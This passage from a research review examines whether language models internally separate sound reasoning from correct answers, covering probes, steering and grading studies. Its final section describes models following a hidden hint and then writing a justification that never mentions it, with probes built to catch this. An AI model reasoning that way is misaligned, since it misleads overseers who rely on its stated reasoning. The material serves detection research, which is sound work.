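The 4B probe didn't beat the rule in any of ten training runs, although it was given the whole finished chain and trained directly on the locations of failing steps. On the smaller model, probes trained on final answers or rollout values also did worse than the rule. A correct prediction would still leave a lot of text to search, since the allowed range covers five steps of at least 400 tokens each.

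The activations may still contain information about the location. Averaging five of the 4B probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training schemes. The labels are also noisy, because they depend on only 4 to 16 continuations per prefix. The researchers labeled 815 PIT chains in two separate rounds, and 84 of them received different types in the two rounds. In addition, for about half of all chains, the activations recorded for the final step came from an earlier step by mistake.

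A search that used the rollout values directly came within two steps of the failing step in 80.4% of cases, after checking an average of 6.6 prefixes per chain. But those same values had defined the failing step, so the search's score isn't comparable with the probes'. Subhnil and colleagues tested only Qwen3 on mathematics, so it isn't known whether their results carry over to other subjects.

### Detectors designed to discount wording

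Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, try to stop a probe from relying on wording by discarding the activation vectors and keeping only the changes between layers:

*d*ₜ,ₗ = *h*ₜ,ₗ₊₁ − *h*ₜ,ₗ.

Suppose one entry of the vector represents the current word and stays at 5 across two successive layers, while another entry rises from 1 to 3. The differences are 0 and 2, so subtracting removes the constant information about the word. A small recurrent network then processes the differences for every token and layer in order. Damirchi and colleagues first tried simpler measures, such as the size of each change and how sharply its direction turns, but none worked consistently across datasets.

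The subtraction makes wording harder to use as a shortcut, but doesn't rule it out. A token's differences add up to its last vector minus its first, so a network that uses every layer could recover much of what the subtraction hides.

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) argues that the differences also discard useful information, because the meaning of a change can depend on where it starts. Its detector therefore adds two limited descriptions of the vectors themselves. The first is whichever of 128 learned codes is nearest to the vector at the end of the answer. The second is the direction, but not the length, of the vectors in six middle layers.

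The researchers trained each detector on one multiple-choice benchmark and tested it on others. The table shows how often each detector picked the right answer using activations from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Trained on | Linear probe | Differences only | Three-part detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 64.1% | 63.2% | 75.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 64.0% | 67.0% | 73.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 56.0% | 60.8% | 70.4% |
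| CommonsenseQA | 58.1% | 65.7% | 72.7% |
| Social IQa | 55.3% | 62.6% | 72.0% |
| HellaSwag | 45.6% | 58.2% | 66.7% |

The evidence that the detectors transfer is good. The differences alone beat the linear probe in five of six cases, and the three-part detector did best in all six. On ARC-Challenge, a regression on the last token's activation vector explained 8.6% of the variation in an answer's wording, while a regression on the differences explained only 0.7%. The researchers excluded two other datasets because picking the shortest answer would have been right on 89% of the questions in one and 96% in the other.

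But both detectors learned only which candidate answer was right. The benchmarks in the table don't include a chain of thought to check, so a high score can't show that a detector recognizes a valid argument. The three-part detector also picked out true statements in factual tests, where the wrong options differed from the right one by a single fact. The researchers conclude that the signal is closer to correctness than to any particular kind of reasoning.

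These detectors transferred better than CRV, even though CRV learned from labeled steps. One reason could be that a model represents the plausibility of an answer in much the same way across subjects, while a mistake in Boolean logic involves different features from a mistake in arithmetic. CRV was also tested on harder transfers, between Boolean expressions, arithmetic and word problems, while the detectors were tested mostly across similar multiple-choice benchmarks.

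## Do models represent sound reasoning separately from right answers?

Detectors trained on right and wrong answers can't show whether a model represents sound reasoning separately from right answers. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* comes closer to showing this, because every solution in its main test has a right answer and only the reasoning varies. Its probes found a difference between sound and flawed solutions, but that difference may lie in how the model judged them. The model was also reading solutions rather than writing its own.

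### Flawed solutions with right answers

The paper came out in June 2026 and was later revised. The researchers took correct worked solutions to math problems from GSM8K, MATH and *ProcessBench* and made 1,001 flawed versions that kept the original answer.

| Flaw | Solutions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premises (the question loses a fact) | 258 | The solution uses a class of 24 students, but the question doesn't give the size of the class |
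| Shuffled reasoning | 259 | The total for Monday to Thursday comes before the hours for each day |
| Missing reasoning (an essential step is gone) | 228 | A cyclist has 40 miles left after his first stop, "so" his two stops are 25 miles apart |
| Circular reasoning | 256 | There must be 20 trucks because of an invented principle |

Graders marked each solution from 0 to 3, with 3 for flawless work, so any mark below 3 counted as catching the flaw. As controls, they graded 861 sound solutions with right answers and 861 flawed ones with wrong answers.

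On the two controls, the nine models gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and caught at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers. They also solved at least 94.7% of the problems themselves. But they missed many more flaws when the answer was right.

| Grader | Flawed solutions caught when the answer was right |
|---|---|
| o1 | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7% |
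| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |
| People (on school-level problems only) | 74.5% |

The other four models (GPT-5.4, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7) scored between DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Gemini 3 Flash wrote the solutions with wrong answers, so the models might have recognized them by their style. The researchers had Gemini write 240 new ones in the style of the originals, and the five models they retested still detected between 89% and nearly all of them.

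Process reward models had the same weakness, although they are built to judge steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B caught 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right answers. The researchers suspect that rollout labels are part of the cause, because a model can often fill a gap in a solution and still reach the right answer.

The 195 people in the study each solved three problems and graded nine solutions. They caught flaws behind right answers nearly as often (74.5%) as they solved problems (80.8%). However, their problems all came from GSM8K, while the models also graded solutions to harder MATH problems and did worse on those. People marked down 16.9% of sound solutions, while no model marked down more than 9.5%. Averaging accuracy on sound solutions with accuracy on flawed solutions that had right answers gives 78.8% for people and at least 86.9% for Claude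 Fable 5.

### Are these solutions really unsound?

It is debatable whether a shuffled solution is unsound. GPT-5.4 recalculated every number in one shuffled solution, found them all correct, called the order "not ideal" and gave full marks. Each claim in that solution is true and has support somewhere on the page, so the reasoning is arguably sound but badly presented. Still, the instructions included a shuffled solution that deserved only 1 out of 3, so a model that gave full marks to such a solution had failed to follow them, whether or not it could recognize unsound reasoning.

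A missing step makes a solution incomplete. In the cycling example, the second stop was 15 miles before the end, and the solution leaves out the step 40 − 15 = 25. DeepSeek-R1's output mentioned the gap but attributed it to the student doing the subtraction mentally. The grading instructions mention "logical leaps", but none of their six examples loses marks for a missing step. People scored close to chance on these solutions. They may have overlooked the gaps, or noticed them and thought them too small to matter. In the second case, a low score would partly reflect disagreement with the label.

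Even some of the circular solutions contain a little reasoning. One concerns a collection of 60 vehicles with twice as many cars as trucks. Most of the solution is empty jargon, but it includes a valid check of the answer, that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60. GPT-6 Astra turned this remark into an equation and gave the solution full marks. In their annotation, the researchers treat the equation as the model's invention, which seems a little harsh.

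Missing premises are the clearest case. The reasoning is unsupported because the conclusion depends on facts that aren't in the question. These solutions also contain no traces of editing, because the researchers changed only the question.

The models' written reasoning gives some clues about why they missed the flaws. Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled the chains, and its labels suggest that many models first solved the problem themselves, then compared answers. When the answer was right, they often overlooked a flaw or justified it, but the justifications mostly disappeared when the answer was wrong. The labels are rough, since they matched human labels in only about three quarters of 100 cases.

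### What the first probe detected

The researchers trained their first probe on the sound solutions that GPT-oss-20B accepted and the flawed ones it rejected. They used activations from the last token of each solution, before the model began writing its assessment.

The probe was about 89% accurate on new solutions of these two kinds, but below 50% on flawed solutions that the model had accepted. All the solutions had right answers, so answer correctness can't explain the 89%. When the researchers assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to chance, so the probe hadn't simply memorized its examples.

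The researchers think that when the model accepted a flawed solution, the right answer had corrupted its representation of the flawed reasoning. But the probe may instead have detected the verdict the model was about to give, because that verdict correctly indicated whether the reasoning was sound in every training example.

The probe may instead have mostly learned to recognize the pompous jargon in circular solutions. GPT-oss-20B rejected 93.7% of the circular solutions but only 22.8% of the shuffled ones. If these rates hold for the whole dataset, circular solutions made up about 42% of the flawed examples used to train the probe but only 4% of the accepted ones on which it failed. Shuffled solutions made up about 10% and 46%, respectively. A probe that relied on jargon would pass the first test and fail the second without detecting either soundness or the model's verdict.

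The researchers also trained probes at ten points in the model's written assessment. For sound solutions that the model accepted, the probes' estimated probability that the solution was valid stayed near 1 throughout. For flawed solutions that it accepted, the estimate began near 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. So the activations initially differed between sound and flawed solutions, even when the model went on to accept both. The model might have partly detected the flaw, or it might have been undecided. The later rise is what we would expect if the probes were picking up the model's verdict as it formed.

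### A probe trained on all the solutions

The second probe was trained on all the solutions, but it was still only about 50% accurate on flawed solutions that the model had accepted. The paper concludes that a linear probe can't separate these from sound solutions.

That conclusion is too strong. These solutions are all flawed, so 50% accuracy means the probe labeled half of them flawed. If it gave the same label to only 15% of sound solutions, for example, it would be doing much better than guessing. The 50% is also an average, and the results differ greatly between types of flaw, as the paper's appendix shows. The table gives the percentage of flawed solutions each model rejected, followed by the percentage the probe identified.

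| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7 → 97.3 | 88.3 → 95.8 | 100.0 → 98.1 |
| Missing premises | 68.2 → 66.4 | 63.0 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 78.0 |
| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8 → 84.0 | 17.2 → 84.1 | 50.0 → 92.5 |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1 → 56.9 | 13.7 → 65.5 | 37.5 → 70.0 |

For GPT-oss-20B, the probe identified 84.0% of the shuffled solutions, and the model rejected 22.8%. Even if the probe identified every solution the model rejected, it must also have identified at least 79% of those the model accepted (61.2% of all shuffled solutions). In these cases, the probe can't have been detecting only the model's verdict.

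But it may have detected the shuffled order rather than a fault in the reasoning. A shuffled solution might open with "So" or give a total before its parts, and a classifier given only the text could probably detect this. The model may also represent the order as unusual but harmless, which is how GPT-5.4 described it in its written assessment.

Removing a premise is a better test because it leaves the solution's text unchanged. In this test, the probe identified 66% to 78% of the flawed solutions, at most 5 percentage points more than the model itself rejected. The probe therefore added little where the conclusion most clearly lacked support, and it helped most where the flaw left visible traces in the text. The paper doesn't report how often the probe labeled sound solutions as flawed or how well a text-only classifier did, which makes these figures harder to interpret.

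### Patching in a wrong answer

To test whether the right answer helped flawed solutions pass, the patching experiment swapped in the activations from an answer that was 1 too high. The table shows how often the verdict changed from correct to incorrect. For comparison, the first column shows how often it changed when the answer was edited in the text itself.

| Model | Answer changed in the text | Activations patched in all layers | Activations patched in one layer |
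|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

The researchers applied the one-layer patch at the layer where a probe had best predicted validity. The rates are lower but still substantial in the three Qwen models.

The answer clearly affects the verdict, but the model can reject a patched solution without detecting its flawed reasoning, because the patch makes the model treat the answer as wrong. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-oss-20B first accepted a jargon-filled solution that gave 21*a*⁵ as its leading term. After the patch, the model treated the term as 22*a*⁵ and rejected the solution for its wrong coefficient, but still didn't flag the jargon.

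The researchers call a right answer causally necessary for these failures, but GPT-oss-20B still accepted about 30% of the solutions when the text contained the wrong answer. Applying the same patch to sound solutions would be a useful addition. If the model's verdicts on those changed equally often, the patch would show how the model checks answers and nothing about how it checks reasoning.

In all of these tests, the models graded solutions the researchers supplied. Even if a probe had found a perfect soundness signal, researchers would have to test it again on chains the model wrote itself.

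### Valid arguments with false conclusions

In that study's main test, all the flawed solutions had right answers, so the test couldn't compare sound and flawed reasoning among wrong answers. Syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, make it easy to create every combination of valid or invalid reasoning with a true or false conclusion. "All canines are cats, and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid, because the conclusion follows from the premises, but the conclusion is false. "No dogs are cats, and no canines are cats, so some dogs are canines" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises.

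Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models on 1,280 syllogisms. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B judged validity correctly, first without a chain of thought and then with one.

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion follows | 100% → 98.7% | 60.9% → 93.1% |
| Conclusion doesn't follow | 67.5% → 86.6% | 98.0% → 100% |

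Without a chain of thought, the model often rejected valid arguments for false conclusions and accepted invalid arguments for true ones. Writing out its reasoning removed most of this bias.

The researchers looked for a matching overlap in the activations. To get a validity direction, they averaged the vectors recorded just before the model answered "valid" and subtracted the average before "invalid". They got a truth direction the same way from "true" and "false" answers in a separate task, where the model judged the conclusions alone. In the layers where these directions worked best for steering, their cosine similarity was 0.48 to 0.64 in the two main models, where 1 would mean identical directions and 0 would mean directions at right angles. The validity direction had a similarity of only −0.17 to 0.13 with directions from two unrelated tasks. Steering along the truth direction also changed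 verdicts about validity, and steering along the validity direction changed verdicts about truth.

The two directions overlap only partly. Their similarity is 0.64, so the component of the validity direction at right angles to the truth direction has 77% of the validity direction's length. That component could carry information about validity alone, although the paper doesn't test it separately.

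Both directions come from the model's own verdicts, not from the true labels, so they show how the model represents judging an argument valid. Some of the overlap could come from the wording of the replies, since steering worked best in late layers, where the model is preparing its reply, and "valid" and "true" are related words. Having the model reply with arbitrary letters would help to check this. Validity is also only part of soundness, since a valid syllogism can start from a false premise.

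In a final experiment, the researchers steered the models with the difference between their average activations in the two tasks. Qwen2.5-32B had been 34.8 points more accurate on arguments where truth and validity agreed than on those where they conflicted, and steering cut this gap to 7.2 points. Its overall accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so steering reduced the bias without making the model much better at logic. The paper reports a much larger accuracy gain for Qwen3-14B, from 86.54% to 96.70%, but the second figure matches that model's accuracy with a chain of thought and may be a copying error.

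### Attention heads that compare two numbers

At least one study, *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025), has looked at individual attention heads while holding the answer fixed. Four small models judged short solutions to addition problems. The researchers put errors in the sum, the final answer or both, so the solutions covered all four combinations of right or wrong answers and sound or flawed reasoning.

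| Solution | Sum | Answer | Do the numbers match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 13 apples | Right | Right | Yes |
| 5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 13 apples | Wrong | Right | No |
| 5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 16 apples | Right | Wrong | No |
| 5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples | Wrong | Wrong | Yes |

The researchers first traced which connections in each network affected its verdict. Several led to what they call consistency heads in the lower and middle layers. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, one such head linked the second digit of the answer strongly to the second digit of the sum when the two numbers matched, and weakly when they didn't. The first digit was always 1, so it gave no information.

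This head tracks whether two numbers agree, not whether the reasoning is sound or the answer is correct. Among solutions with right answers, it responds more strongly to sound reasoning than to flawed. The pattern reverses among solutions with wrong answers, so the first two rows alone could make the head look like a soundness detector.

The models' mistakes fit this account. Each test pair had one solution with an error and one without. The models classified 60.5% to 99.0% of pairs correctly when an error in the sum made the numbers disagree, but only 3.4% to 41.0% when the same wrong number appeared in both places. The researchers then ran a model on a solution with matching wrong numbers, but gave a few consistency heads the attention patterns from a solution with mismatched numbers. Detection improved considerably in all four models, but the researchers had to multiply the patterns by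 more than 3, which made the intervention stronger than anything in the original runs.

All the models could calculate the sums themselves. But in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a probe could read the correct sum only from higher layers, after the consistency heads had made their comparison. Feeding activations from layer 22 back into layer 1 greatly improved the model's detection of matching errors. The model therefore had the information it needed to reject the false step, but it seems to have computed it too late for the check.

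These were one-line sums in fixed templates, and the models were again reading them rather than writing them. No published study appears to compare the activity of single neurons or sparse autoencoder features between a model's own sound and flawed chains that reach the same right answer. It is less clear whether anyone has tried this with experts, the alternative feed-forward blocks that some models switch between.

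Some studies come close to separating sound reasoning from right answers. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) trains an autoencoder on whole steps, and its features predicted whether a step was correct and logical at least 10% more accurately than always guessing the more common label. The study assesses the steps themselves but doesn't hold the final answer fixed. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) controls for difficulty by comparing the outputs of attention heads across several chains for the same problem, but it sorts the chains by their final answers.

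A signal that probes can detect may not be useful for steering. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports that probes could detect from a model's activations whether its reasoning was correct, but steering along the resulting directions didn't consistently improve the reasoning. Even directions optimized to make right answers more likely didn't consistently improve it.

### Detecting when a hint decides the answer

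In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied chains that the models themselves wrote. They looked for motivated reasoning, in which a model chooses an answer because of a hint and then writes a justification for it. This concerns faithfulness rather than soundness, but both relate to the process behind an answer.

The researchers gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and repeated this with the hint pointing to each option in turn. Some hints quoted an expert, some put the option in an earlier reply by the model, and some hid it in the prompt's metadata. The researchers counted a response as motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, and as aligned if the model chose that option both with and without the hint. For the expert and metadata hints, they removed chains of thought that mentioned the hint.

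The next test was whether a nonlinear probe could distinguish motivated responses from aligned ones. At the end of the chain, the probe did better than GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the prompt, the whole chain and the answer. Before the chain began, the probe did about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the full text. A harder test also required distinguishing motivated responses from those where the model would resist the hint. The probe's AUROC on this test, before the chain began, was between 0.65 and 0.82.

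Another probe tracked which option an expert hint favored while Qwen3-8B answered general-knowledge questions. In one middle layer, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the chain, close to chance (25%) midway through, and 95% at the end. The hint seems to become readable again as the model prepares its answer, though the chain never mentions it.

Motivated and aligned responses both end with the hinted option, so the probe can't separate them by detecting whether the model followed the hint. But the two groups differ greatly in how often that option is right. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly without hints, and each question is then repeated with a hint toward each option in turn. Of the 100 hints that match the model's original answers, 80 point to the right option, compared with only 20 of the other 300. If the model is equally likely to follow any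 of these 300, about 7% of its motivated responses will be right, compared with 80% of the aligned ones. A probe that detected only whether the hinted option was right would then have an AUROC of about 0.87.

The real probes may therefore have relied partly on answer correctness. They may also have detected uncertainty, since hints presumably change a model's answer more easily when it is uncertain. Mirtaheri and Belkin say that models may process helpful hints differently from misleading ones, and leave this to future work.

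Their data could support a cleaner test. Researchers could keep only the cases where the hint pointed to the right option, then compare responses where the model switched from a wrong answer with those where it was right all along. They could also match the two groups on the model's confidence without the hint. If the probe could still tell the groups apart, it would be detecting how the model reached its answer. People would then have to grade the chains for soundness, because a model that follows a hint to the right answer can still write a sound argument for it.
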